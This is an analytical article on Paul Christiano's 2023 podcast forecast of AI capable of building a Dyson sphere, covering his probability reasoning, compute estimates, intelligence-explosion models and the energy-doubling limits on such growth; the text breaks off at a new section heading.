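# Paul Christiano's 2023 forecast of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere: 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040

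## What Christiano was asked and what he answered

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. He led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers). By autumn 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded. On 31 October that year, he appeared in a three-hour interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. About 24 minutes in, he gave a 15% chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere by 2030, and 40% by 2040.

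People who work on AI call numbers like these a person's timelines, meaning the probabilities the person gives for when AI will reach a stated level. The level matters as much as the dates, and most timelines are about something like human-level AI. AI capable of building a Dyson sphere is a much stranger thing to forecast, and what Christiano's two percentages mean depends on how one interprets that ability.

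### A billion times the sunlight on Earth

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical set of structures around a star that captures most of its light. Olaf Stapledon described one in his 1937 novel *Star Maker*, and the physicist Freeman Dyson took up the idea in a 1960 paper about searching for other civilisations by their infrared radiation. A planet catches only a tiny fraction of its star's light, so a civilisation whose energy use kept growing would eventually have to collect the light in space. Engineers can at least sketch a Dyson swarm, made of many separate collectors, each on its own orbit. Nobody expects a solid shell.

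Christiano said he understood "Dyson sphere" to mean something like a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that falls on Earth. That is roughly right, since the Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, a ratio of roughly 2.2 billion. A swarm of collectors that caught half the Sun's light would capture about 1.1 billion times the energy that reaches Earth.

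A second baseline, easily confused with the first, is humanity's current energy use of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, around a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing from there to a full Dyson sphere means an increase of about twenty trillion times, or 44 doublings. A minute or so after his answer, Christiano spoke of a billionfold growth from where we are today, which would be only 30 doublings. He was speaking off the cuff and said "give or take", but the extra 14 doublings matter when estimating how long construction would take.

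### The exchange

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, after a long discussion of what a good world with advanced AI might look like, Patel asked by when there would be an AI "capable of building a Dyson sphere". He invited confidence intervals and said he understood that the numbers would be tentative.

Christiano first said that this was a slightly odd way to put the question, because he thought of building a Dyson sphere as "a property of a civilization that depends on a lot of physical infrastructure". He then explained what he took a Dyson sphere to be, said he mostly thinks about the chance of something happening within five or ten years, and gave his figures of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He immediately added that they were six to nine months old and that he hadn't revisited them in a while. In the machine-made transcript he calls them "cash numbers", almost certainly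 a mishearing of "cached numbers", meaning figures he had worked out earlier and was now recalling. Later in the conversation he guessed that the 40% might be even older.

Patel asked for a date with error bars, and Christiano gave two cumulative probabilities. The 40% by 2040 includes the 15% by 2030, which leaves 25 percentage points for the decade between them and 60 for everything after 2040, including never. If no such AI exists by 2030, the figures by themselves imply a chance of 25/85, about 29%, for the following ten years. Christiano didn't give a median, but it must be later than 2040.

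### Capable, built, and by when

"Capable of building" could mean several things. On the weakest reading, an AI would qualify if it could work out a sound design and direct the construction, however many decades that took. The strongest reading requires a sphere that is already running. Christiano's explanation doesn't fit the weakest reading very well. One reason he gave for not putting his 2030 figure higher was the scale of the industrialisation, along with doubt about whether anyone could develop technology that fast. That would hardly matter if a good plan were enough. But he never said that he was picturing a finished sphere by the date. The reading that best fits both his objection and his reasons is probably an intermediate one, in which AI and industry together have grown to the point where civilisation could build a Dyson sphere if it chose to. This is still vague, because it doesn't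 specify how much of the growth must already have happened.

It also makes the forecast about a whole society rather than a single AI system. A model in a data centre can't build anything without machines to direct, and how good those machines have to be depends on the model. Christiano had made this point in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, while arguing against a report that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at around 1%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) The report treated cheap, capable robots as a separate hurdle with its own probability. He replied that a powerful enough AI could use existing robot bodies, that a weak one would need wildly superhuman bodies, and that for AI in between, which he later clarified meant human-level AI, humanoid robots would be good enough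 even if they cost millions of dollars each. If that's right, there is no fixed level of intelligence at which an AI becomes capable of building a Dyson sphere, because whether a given system could do it may depend on how many robots the world already has.

When defending the 15%, Christiano started to say that six years was not a lot of time, then corrected himself to "six years and 3 months". Counting back that far from 1 January 2030 gives 1 October 2023, a plausible recording date for an episode released at the end of that month. So "by 2030" means by the start of 2030, and "by 2040" presumably means by the start of 2040. Scoring the forecast at the end of 2030 would allow 87 months instead of 75. With growth as fast as a Dyson sphere would require, the extra year could change the result.

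### Why forecast something so remote?

Asking when AI could build a Dyson sphere is a way of asking when AI will transform the world, which is what people want to know. The usual term is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. People can argue for years over whether a given product meets that definition. Tests of conversation or exam performance are worse, because a system can pass them and leave the economy much as it was. A Dyson sphere is a clearer threshold because no product launch could be mistaken for the ability to capture a star's output, and a civilisation close to having that ability would already have been transformed.

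Christiano seems to have used it this way. Near the end of the episode, Patel asked him how his timelines had changed over the years. Christiano went through his forecasts from 2011, 2016 and 2019, all for "insane" or "crazy" AI, and ended the series with the 15% and 40%, as if the milestone had been the same all along.

In the forum comments, Christiano said that he doesn't often think about AGI timelines, especially under a definition as demanding as the report's. He thinks instead about transformative AI, or about AI with as much economic impact as a simulated human available at some given price. He prefers to look at overall economic impact because one can always find some task that AI systems still can't do, and finding one is not very informative. He pointed out that AIs could similarly list tasks that humans can't do, but would be wrong to conclude from the list that human economies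 must grow slowly.

He then half-conceded that his dislike of AGI as a milestone might be his own problem. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that had posed the question about AGI, could as well have asked about "100000x electricity production", and he would have made broadly the same arguments. The world generates about 3.4 × 10¹² watts of electricity on average, so 100,000 times as much would be about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is twice the sunlight that falls on the whole planet, but still about a billion times short of a Dyson sphere. If Christiano would argue in much the same way about both, the exact amount of energy can't matter much to his forecast. He must think that once AI is driving growth of this kind, the remaining growth would take little time compared with the wait for the AI.

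But someone who doesn't share that assumption can't read the forecast as being about AI alone, because it also depends on how hard a Dyson sphere is to build. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that people have thought hard about how good AI systems might get but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are, including Dyson spheres. It proposes defining the technology concretely, then choosing an assumption about the AI (for instance, that each AI worker can stand in for a remote employee and needs one high-end chip to run), and then estimating how long such a workforce would take to build the technology.

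In symbols, let *A* be the date at which AI can do human jobs and *L* the lag from then until a Dyson sphere is within reach. The forecast is about the sum:

P(sphere by *T*) = P(*A* + *L* ≤ *T*)

Two people who agree completely about *A* could still give very different answers to Patel's question if one thinks *L* is two years and the other thinks it is fifty. Someone sure that a Dyson sphere is physically impractical should answer close to zero for every date, whatever they expect from AI. Christiano's Dyson sphere numbers are informative about AI only because he had a short lag in mind, about two years.

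His more recent forecasts avoid the problem by leaving out the sphere. In a second interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if developers don't slow down. He had just been talking about AI much better than humans at almost everything. By then he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). A forecast of superintelligence in that sense is about *A*, or something not long after it, and doesn't involve energy, so comparing the one-in-three with the 15% doesn't show how much he has changed his mind.

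### How the Dyson sphere dropped out

Patel began to overlook the Dyson sphere qualifier within seconds. He first responded that the 40% seemed long, and compared it with what Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had told him on an earlier episode. But as Patel recounted it, Amodei's forecast was for AI that could pass for a well-educated human for an hour or so of conversation. Christiano still had the qualifier in mind, and asked whether Patel's complaint was that 15% by 2030 "for Dyson sphere" was too low, or 40% by 2040.

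The two then moved among several milestones without always saying so, and someone who starts listening in the middle could easily assume they are all the same event. One was the drop-in replacement, an AI system that can take over a human's job without anyone rearranging the job around it. Christiano distinguished this from a system that is clever enough in principle but needs a lot of preparation before it is useful at work. Patel also asked about AI that could replace basically all human cognitive labour, and he asked what would shift the forecast to "20% by 2040 or 60% by 2040" without naming a milestone.

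In the list of topics at the top of the episode page, Patel promises an account of why Christiano has "relatively modest timelines (40% by 2040, 15% by 2030)", but doesn't specify what the timelines are for. The next item mentions the "post-AGI world", so most readers will assume he means AGI. Podcast directories such as Global Player reproduce Patel's blurb with the same unexplained numbers. The word "modest" makes readers more likely to mistake the forecast for one about AGI, because a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 would be fairly cautious by the standards of Patel's guests. A 40% chance of being able to enclose the Sun by then is not modest by anybody's standards, and Christiano had been joking when he described himself as holding a nice, moderate position of "only a 15% chance".

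The mistake can only understate the chance of human-level AI. Since *L* can't be negative, AI that does human jobs by a given date must be at least as likely as a Dyson sphere by that date, and any real lag makes it more likely. Christiano said that having the sphere by 2030 would probably require AI doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview, so by late 2026 or late 2027. Quoting "15% by 2030" as his odds of human-level AI therefore takes a probability that applies to those earlier dates and attaches it to a date two or three years later.

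## How he arrived at 15% and 40%

A Dyson sphere by 2030 would need AI to be doing human jobs by about 2027, so Christiano's 15% depended mostly on what he expected from the next three or four years. When Patel asked why the figure was so low, Christiano described the two extremes of the usual argument and put himself somewhere between them. People who expect very fast progress point out that AI is already pretty smart and improving quickly, and that nobody can say exactly what it won't be able to do. People who expect very slow progress answer that everything takes a really long time, especially industrialisation on this scale.

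He agreed with parts of both. Progress was fast enough that he couldn't say what would prevent such AI. But he saw little proof, even in principle, of AI doing very useful intellectual work in 2023, so he had no series of yearly achievements to extrapolate from. He also believed that things take longer than people think. He felt this more strongly about periods of three or four years than about ten or twenty, which is part of why his 2030 figure is so much lower than his 2040 one.

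### Half of a half, less deductions

Patel suggested counting in model generations rather than years. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the best public model, and he guessed that training it had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Christiano noted that OpenAI hadn't published a figure). He supposed that developers could produce two more generations, GPT-5 and GPT-6, within four years. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) also needs about ten times as much data to get the most out of its training, so each generation takes a hundred times the computation. Two generations therefore multiply the computation by 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

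Christiano talked in terms of effective training compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. He decided to consider a system with about five orders of magnitude more effective training compute than GPT-4.

Would such a system be at least as smart as a human in all the ways that matter for work? He called it 50-50, and said he might be just making up numbers. Even if it was, companies might need a lot of what he called schlep before they could use it: gathering data from the job, fine-tuning the model on that data and changing how people work. A human hire picks up much of this by watching colleagues, and Christiano thought that fine-tuning was a quite different way to learn. He gave another 50% to the system not needing a large amount of schlep. So the chance of a drop-in replacement at that scale was

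0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This is only valid if the second 50% is the chance of little schlep *given* that the system is smart enough. He seems to have meant it that way, but the number could arguably be higher, because a system that smart could do much of the schlep itself.

He then lowered the probability to allow for slowdowns. Governments or companies might deliberately hold the technology back, wisely or not. People might be bad at deploying it, and developers might fail to train a GPT-6-scale system within three or four years. He put no numbers on these risks, but going from 25% to 15% means cutting the probability by two-fifths, which three independent relative reductions of about 15% each would do. That cut also has to cover the risk that the sphere takes longer than the two years or so he allowed for it.

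His inputs changed as he talked. At first, he put the chance that a GPT-6-scale system would still need a lot of work at between a half and two-thirds, and said "let's call it 50%". A few minutes later, the two halves implied 75%. If he had kept the 50% and made the same deductions, he would have got 30% for 2030, twice his actual forecast. The difference reflects how loosely grounded the 15% is, more than any fault in his arithmetic.

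### Why 40% didn't fit

Patel saw a bigger problem with the 2040 figure. He asked how the chance of the whole transformation could still be only 40% by then if there was an even chance of roughly human-level intelligence within four years. That would leave another decade for scaling and plenty of time for the tedious work of putting AI to use.

Christiano acknowledged that all the numbers were "pretty made up". He said the 40% probably dated from before ChatGPT, or at least from before he had seen GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If he made up new inputs, as he had just been doing, and derived a Dyson sphere forecast from them, he would get something like 60% by 2040. He had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection.

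He had guessed the forecast's age correctly. In an online discussion in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he gave the same probabilities, about 15% by 2030 and about 40% by 2040, though for a "singularity" rather than a Dyson sphere. So he had not changed either number in response to the two most talked-about AI releases of the period.

He didn't show how he would get 60%, but a rough calculation can produce it. By 2040, schlep should matter much less, because people will have had over a decade to do it. If further scaling and better algorithms raise the chance of a smart enough system from 50% to 80%, and slowdowns push a quarter of those cases past 2040, the result is 60%. To get 40% from the same 80%, slowdowns would have to delay half of those cases, which someone could believe but Christiano didn't argue for.

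He did expect less scaling in the 2030s than in the years just ahead. He thought, while stressing that he was not an expert, that AI hardware would make up about 5% of the following year's output from the most advanced chip factories, and that only a small part of that would go into very large training runs. Developers could therefore scale up by another factor of ten or a hundred mostly by taking chips from other uses. After that they would need new factories and enormous data centres, which he expected to cause years of delay.

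He thought algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly. Language models had improved rapidly because the field started small and kept growing, so each time the problems got twice as hard, twice as many people were working on them. He thought the field could go from hundreds of people effectively searching for improvements to perhaps tens of thousands, but no field can keep growing like that forever. Even so, he guessed that better algorithms would add three or perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective training compute by 2040. That is most of the five orders of magnitude he had been imagining for GPT-6, without any more hardware, and it makes 40% look even lower.

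### How smart does it have to get?

Patel kept comparing Christiano's view with Dario Amodei's picture of scaling, which seemed to Patel to leave no room for schlep. As he understood it, a model two generations past GPT-4 would just be extremely smart, and companies wouldn't have to rearrange much for it. He described the basic intuition as training being a big blob of compute, where making the blob bigger makes the model smarter.

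Christiano fully agreed that bigger models should get smarter, and said it would be really weird if they didn't. But he objected that the argument isn't quantitative. Researchers could extrapolate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and compare their impressions of successive models. But nobody knew how to use either to predict whether a model could do a job, let alone automate research. Some people concluded that because GPT-4 seemed a lot smarter than GPT-3.5, four more such steps would be enough. Christiano found that "a hard call to make".

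Christiano disagreed with Amodei less than it may seem. He said he might give similar or even higher odds of something really crazy happening in the next year. He guessed that Amodei's probability was concentrated around a particular year, while his own was spread more evenly over the coming ones. He also sympathised more with people who couldn't see how it would fail to happen in three years than with those who were sure it wouldn't happen in eight. His probability was spread widely because he didn't know where the threshold was, so it could be reached early or late.

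He was more sceptical about scaling up GPT-4's code unchanged. He expected even that to produce a drop-in replacement at some size, but he thought the size was very large. Data would run short, and, probably worse, predicting the next word teaches a model less and less as it gets smarter. He thought that scaling anything up by five orders of magnitude requires some changes and that people would make them, so he didn't conclude that the field needed some unknown breakthrough.

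Christiano thought economic value would be more useful to extrapolate than impressions of a chatbot once AI systems were doing actual jobs, because one could then reason from one automated job to the next. Patel objected that chimpanzees getting gradually smarter would be worth basically nothing to an employer until they were nearly human, and then suddenly worth a great deal. Christiano doubted this, at least for intensely domesticated chimps that were trying to be useful employees. But he thought the gap between chimps and humans might well be smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a single new generation of models could jump over it. He therefore expected a fairly abrupt change, with a clear economic trend appearing perhaps only a year or two before the end.

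### A month of work as a single training example

Christiano's forecast mostly reflects uncertainty about how far away we were from AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. He also thought it might be further away than it looked, because training AI to do long tasks could be much more expensive than training it to do short ones.

Next-word prediction gives a model very frequent feedback, because every word in a text is a separate exercise with the answer right after it. If the goal is instead for a model to learn as much from a month in a job as a good employee would, each exercise lasts a month. Christiano's worst case was that the cost of training rises in proportion to the length of the task, which he considered "just quite plausible".

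A working month is 167 hours, or about 600,000 seconds. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, METR researcher Kwa stands by a straight-line projection in which AI reaches tasks of that length in 2030. If people produce a word a second, ten trillion words contain ten trillion next-word exercises but fewer than 17 million month-long ones. If the compute an exercise needs is strictly proportional to its length, a month-long exercise needs 600,000 times as much as a one-second exercise. That is nearly six orders of magnitude, more than the whole increase from GPT-4 to Christiano's imagined GPT-6.

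Strict proportionality is probably too pessimistic, and Christiano gave part of the reason. Everything an employee has learned about a job helps to predict what they will write next, so a language model trained on very long documents already gets some training on the long task, though from far fewer effective examples. A model may also be able to combine short skills without training on every combination, in which case it would need less training than strict proportionality implies.

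### What brains suggest

His main consideration on the other side was that a human becomes an expert in a subject from vastly less data than a language model would need on any plausible trend. Christiano tried to estimate the gap on air, starting from a synapse (a connection between brain cells) that fires once a second for 20 years, but the result was largely inconclusive. He still thought machine learning was probably at least three or four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a brain.

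He read that as an argument for short timelines, although it sounds discouraging. He had once made what he called a "pretty insane seeming" comparison between things made by evolution and things made by people: leaves and solar panels, muscles and motors, eyes and cameras, livers and industrial chemistry. The evolved versions were usually better, by about three orders of magnitude in operating efficiency and performance, and by up to five or six in the energy needed to manufacture them, because bodies build complicated organs with very little energy. Where the human versions were better, there was normally a simple explanation. Wheels, for example, work well because people can pave the ground first, which animals can't. A brain that learns a thousand or ten thousand times more efficiently than a neural network would therefore fit the usual pattern, and no special secret about intelligence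 would be needed to explain it.

It also suggests an amount of computation. Patel had brought up a figure of 10²⁴ from a forecasting exercise by Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, and remembered it as the number of bytes a person takes in over a lifetime. Christiano replied that the exercise was mostly about the operations a brain performs. A thousand times 10²⁴ operations is 10²⁷, the training compute Christiano named, which he said was "not so far" off. That is only 50 times Patel's guess for GPT-4, or less than one generation. If the gap is four orders of magnitude instead of three, the amount is 500 times his guess, still well short of two generations.

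The brain comparison puts human-level learning less than three orders of magnitude past GPT-4, while the worst case for long tasks could add nearly six to whatever short tasks require. Neither is strong evidence. As Christiano admitted, most people would object to how he picked the things to compare, and the long-task argument had no measurements behind it. Because the evidence is this weak and the estimates are this far apart, a 50% chance at five orders of magnitude is reasonable, but so is 30% or 70%.

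### Which number he trusted less

Christiano listed several of his past forecasts for Patel. In 2011, he expected no "insane" AI for ten years, and then a chance that levelled off at about 1% a year. In 2016, he expected nothing crazy for five years, and then a chance of 1% or 2% a year. By 2019, he put the chance at about 10% by 2030 and 25% or 30% by 2040.

These are recollections, but they fit fairly well with an October 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said there that if people with short timelines were right, the figures would be 15% within ten years and 35% within twenty. His own timelines in 2023 were shorter than that.

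He described his 2030 figure as fairly stable and his 2040 figure as rising. He explained that each year without transformative AI lowers a 2030 forecast a lot, because few years remain, but AI progress had been good enough to roughly cancel this out. A 2040 forecast falls much less each year, and the same progress removes many of the ways in which AI might have failed to arrive at all. By this reasoning, the 2040 figure should have risen a lot.

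Converting the forecasts into yearly chances makes it easier to see whether it had. If a probability *P* is spread evenly over *n* years, the chance in each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

A 15% chance over the 6.25 years to the start of 2030 works out to about 2.6% a year. If such AI doesn't exist by then, the stated figures imply a 29% chance of it in the 2030s, or about 3.4% a year. If the 2040 figure were 60% instead, the chance for the decade would be 45/85, or 53%, and the yearly chance would be about 7.3%.

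| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 | Yearly chance before 2030 | Yearly chance in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, as he recalled it | 10% | 25–30% | about 1% | 1.8–2.5% |
| 2023, as stated | 15% | 40% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 2023, with his fresher guess for 2040 | 15% | 60% | 2.6% | 7.3% |

His estimate for 2030 was less stable than he suggested. It had risen from 10% to 15% with four fewer years left, so the implied yearly chance before 2030 had more than doubled. The implied yearly chance in the 2030s had risen by a smaller proportion, even though he said his views had changed most for that decade.

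Spreading the 15% evenly over the years to 2030 also makes the 40% look more reasonable than it is. AI capable of building a Dyson sphere could hardly have arrived in 2024 or 2025, so nearly all of the 15% must fall in the last few years before the deadline. If it all falls in the final three, the chance is about 5.3% a year, and it would have to drop to 3.4% a year in the 2030s to match the forecast, just when people would be getting through the schlep. Slower scaling might justify some drop, but Christiano didn't defend one. He later said he was "not feeling that bad" about the 15%, but that the 40% was too sticky and should probably be higher.

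In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019 and mostly about the risks of AI, Christiano warned that his numbers were very made up and that he would give different ones if asked again. He added that he sometimes anchors on things he has said before. He joked that if an interviewer told him he had once said 85%, he would answer that it was really probably 82%.

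## From AI that does human jobs to a Dyson sphere in about two years

Christiano's 2030 figure implies a second forecast of how long the world would need to get from AI that does human jobs to the ability to build a Dyson sphere. He and Patel discussed it for less than a minute. Christiano said that having that ability by 2030 would probably require AI that does human jobs within three or four years. Patel replied that this left only about two years for the rest, and supposed that an intelligence explosion would happen in that time. Christiano accepted the couple of years and said it was maybe on the long end among the people Patel had interviewed.

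He added that the length of the gap depends on when it starts. He expected it to last weeks or months if it starts with AI that can do literally all human cognitive labour, because by then the world would be "deep into the singularity". His estimate of a couple of years starts earlier, when AI labour is worth a lot compared with human labour but people can still do some things that AI can't.

If job-level AI arrives three to four years after the interview, between October 2026 and October 2027, 39 to 27 months remain until the start of 2030. By Christiano's own numbers, the gap is therefore slightly more than two years even at the later date. Patel's figure seems to come from subtracting four years from six.

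The 2030 forecast is much more sensitive to this gap than the 2040 forecast. If the gap were five years instead of two, job-level AI would have had to arrive by the start of 2025. It didn't, so the 2030 probability would already be zero. For the 2040 forecast, the longer gap would only move the deadline for job-level AI from the start of 2038 to the start of 2035.

### Shulman's faster version

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had described a very fast takeoff to Patel in an interview that June.

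Shulman reasons from how much research each improvement in computing takes. Over one long period, he said, the amount of computing that a dollar buys rose a millionfold, while the research effort behind it rose only 18-fold. Computing per dollar therefore doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. Extra computing doesn't ordinarily produce more chip designers, but if AI systems do the designing, twice as much computing means about twice as many designers, and the industry gains far more labour than its next improvement requires.

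He thought software mattered more than chips because a better algorithm can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design only helps chips made afterwards. He also expected AI to start speeding up its own development well before it reached human level. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency that used to take eight months might take four, and the improved AI would then speed up the next doubling. By the time AI matched the best people at everything, tens of millions of chips could be doing the work of hundreds of millions of researchers.

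Christiano found this plausible but not that likely. He guessed that Shulman would give something like 60% to "some crazy thing" that he himself would give only 20% or 30%. He never defined the thing exactly, though he had just been talking about a very fast, software-led takeoff. He saw a couple of ways events could depart from that picture, and thought one of them probably would happen.

AI and people may complement each other for a long period. If AI does nine-tenths of the work in a research project almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes only ten times faster, however many copies of the AI are available. If people do only a hundredth, it goes a hundred times faster. Research would therefore speed up gradually as AI took over the tasks that are harder to automate, and people could build chip factories and power stations in the meantime. The jump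 when AI finally does everything would then be smaller than it would have been without this period.

Christiano was also unsure how steeply returns to software research diminish. If they diminish steeply, AI can't improve much on existing chips, and takeoff has to include a large expansion of hardware and electricity production.

Christiano's odds on Shulman's scenario are hard to reconcile with his 15% forecast. He had put the chance of a drop-in replacement in time at 25%, so at least 60% of those cases must lead to a sphere by 2030, even if nobody slows anything down. If only a fast, software-led takeoff could produce a sphere by then, and its chance was 20–30% once such AI existed, the forecast would be 5–7.5%. He must have thought that a broader takeoff, with factories and power stations growing alongside the software, could also produce one in two or three years.

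### Can AI research pay for itself?

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI accelerates its own progress by improving algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Christiano's test for whether this can happen is if doubling research effort at least doubles the efficiency of AI software. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who supply the next doubling of effort.

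Let *E* be all the research done so far and *A* the efficiency of the software, and suppose that each doubling of *E* produces *r* doublings of *A*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research is proportional to *A*:

*A* = *E*^*r* and d*E*/d*t* = *kA*

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1 every doubling takes the same time, while at *r* = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows.

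Christiano said that, across industries, it is pretty good for a field to double its efficiency each time it doubles its investment in research (*r* = 1). Machine learning offers much less data, but he said one can argue for roughly a fourfold gain per doubling of research (*r* = 2). Each doubling would then take 71% as long as the last. If the first took six months, the entire infinite series would fit into 21 months, though something would surely stop progress before it became infinitely fast.

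Christiano thought growing hardware had inflated the fourfold figure. Every couple of years, researchers had moved to a much larger scale, and much of their work went into learning how to use it, which was partly a new task with its own easy improvements. On a fixed stock of chips, the easy improvements would run out much sooner. Even a correction from a fourfold gain to a twofold one would bring *r* down to exactly 1. Christiano ended up at 50-50 on whether a software-only explosion is possible. He believed Shulman accepted the correction in principle, and said that perhaps he should defer to Shulman, who had thought more about the evidence.

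Later work gives Christiano's correction some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times for developers who kept scaling up, and far smaller gains for those who worked with small models. It warns that limits on computing could make better algorithms harder to discover as well as to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were busy scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different improvements, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

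In the best modern check on Christiano's 50-50 estimate, Tadepalli (2026) finds that an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough, which in his model means that each has a return above 1. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability. Running out of efficiency improvements therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than Christiano's complementarity worry, which was about tasks that only people can do.

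Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that this could matter because, if extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments, adding more AI researchers soon stops helping. An explosion would then require returns so high that human researchers could have set one off by themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about the returns, citing central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they call the evidence on computing mixed, and 50-50 still seems about right.

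### Forty-four doublings

Even with extremely good AI researchers, energy use would still have to double 44 times to reach the Sun's output, or 30 times by Christiano's looser "factor of a billion". World energy use has grown about tenfold in the last hundred years, which is slightly more than three doublings.

| Energy use reaches | Doublings | Time per doubling over two years | Time per doubling over 39 months |
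|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that falls on Earth | 13 | 56 days | 91 days |
| A billion times today's use | 30 | 24 days | 40 days |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 17 days | 27 days |

Being able to build a Dyson sphere requires less than finishing one. A civilisation could reasonably count as capable if it had working designs, already used as much energy as falls on Earth, and was doubling that use every few weeks, even with 31 doublings left before the sphere was complete. This makes the forecast much easier to defend, though the 13 doublings needed to reach that point in two years would still be faster than any growth in economic history.

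The early doublings would also be the slowest, because the world has few robots and must first build factories to make more. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that building a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If energy production did not grow in the first nine months of a two-year gap, it would have to double every ten days for the remaining 15 months to match the Sun's output.

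Denain and Rivière also consider a surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, just after Christiano's window closes. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year three years later, but that making more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Their numbers are therefore a better guide to the starting delay than to how fast growth could eventually get.

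*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) does account for machines building each other. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if robots and chips replaced all workers and all output were reinvested. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year. Growth would be slower at first. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

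At that rate, Christiano's two years would be over before the first of the 44 doublings, and even at one doubling a year, all 44 would take until the 2070s. Binder deliberately assumes that technology doesn't improve, and he expects this to be a bad assumption after a few doublings. For a Dyson sphere to follow in two years, technology would have to improve almost immediately, with AI inventing far faster ways of making things and the new machinery running within months.

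### A power grid that copies itself

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, on which Christiano gave comments, Binder tries to estimate how fast much better energy technology could grow. He calculates the energy payback time, which is how long a power system must run to produce the energy used to build it. An economy can't keep doubling in much less than this time. Today's utility-scale solar panels have a payback time of about a year, largely because manufacturers make them sturdy enough to last for decades.

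Binder's solar panels only have to last a year. They are thin plastic films, more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than normal panels. Each has two stacked cells, and the light-absorbing layer in each cell is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries store power for the night. A grid of this kind that sends power 1,000 kilometres generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After including the factories and the delays in processing materials and building plants, Binder gets a minimum doubling time of 16 days. The minimum for his other designs ranges from about 9 to 23 days. Even with a 12-day transport delay at every step of the supply chain, the minimum is still a month or less.

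This is surprisingly close to the 17 days required by the arithmetic. But it is a limit on how fast energy could grow if nothing else held the economy back. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might hold it back, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. In today's economy, making energy free would only raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, since machine tools and steel would then become the constraint. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, and it matters here because the 15% forecast is an estimate of likelihood.

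Land is a harder limit. Covering all of it with these panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, 300 times what humanity uses now, so there is room for only about eight of the 44 doublings. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium sooner, at around 10¹⁴ watts, though Binder thinks seawater could supply the iodine and other designs could do without caesium.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation studying the transition to advanced AI, consider still faster growth. They discuss an industrial explosion in three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without them, and eventually manufacturers build things atom by atom. They discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits natural resources impose. Binder agrees that atomically precise machines might double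 their energy supply in several days if they did all their work locally. If they still had to store power overnight and send it across a country, he expects doubling would again take weeks.

### Taking Mercury apart

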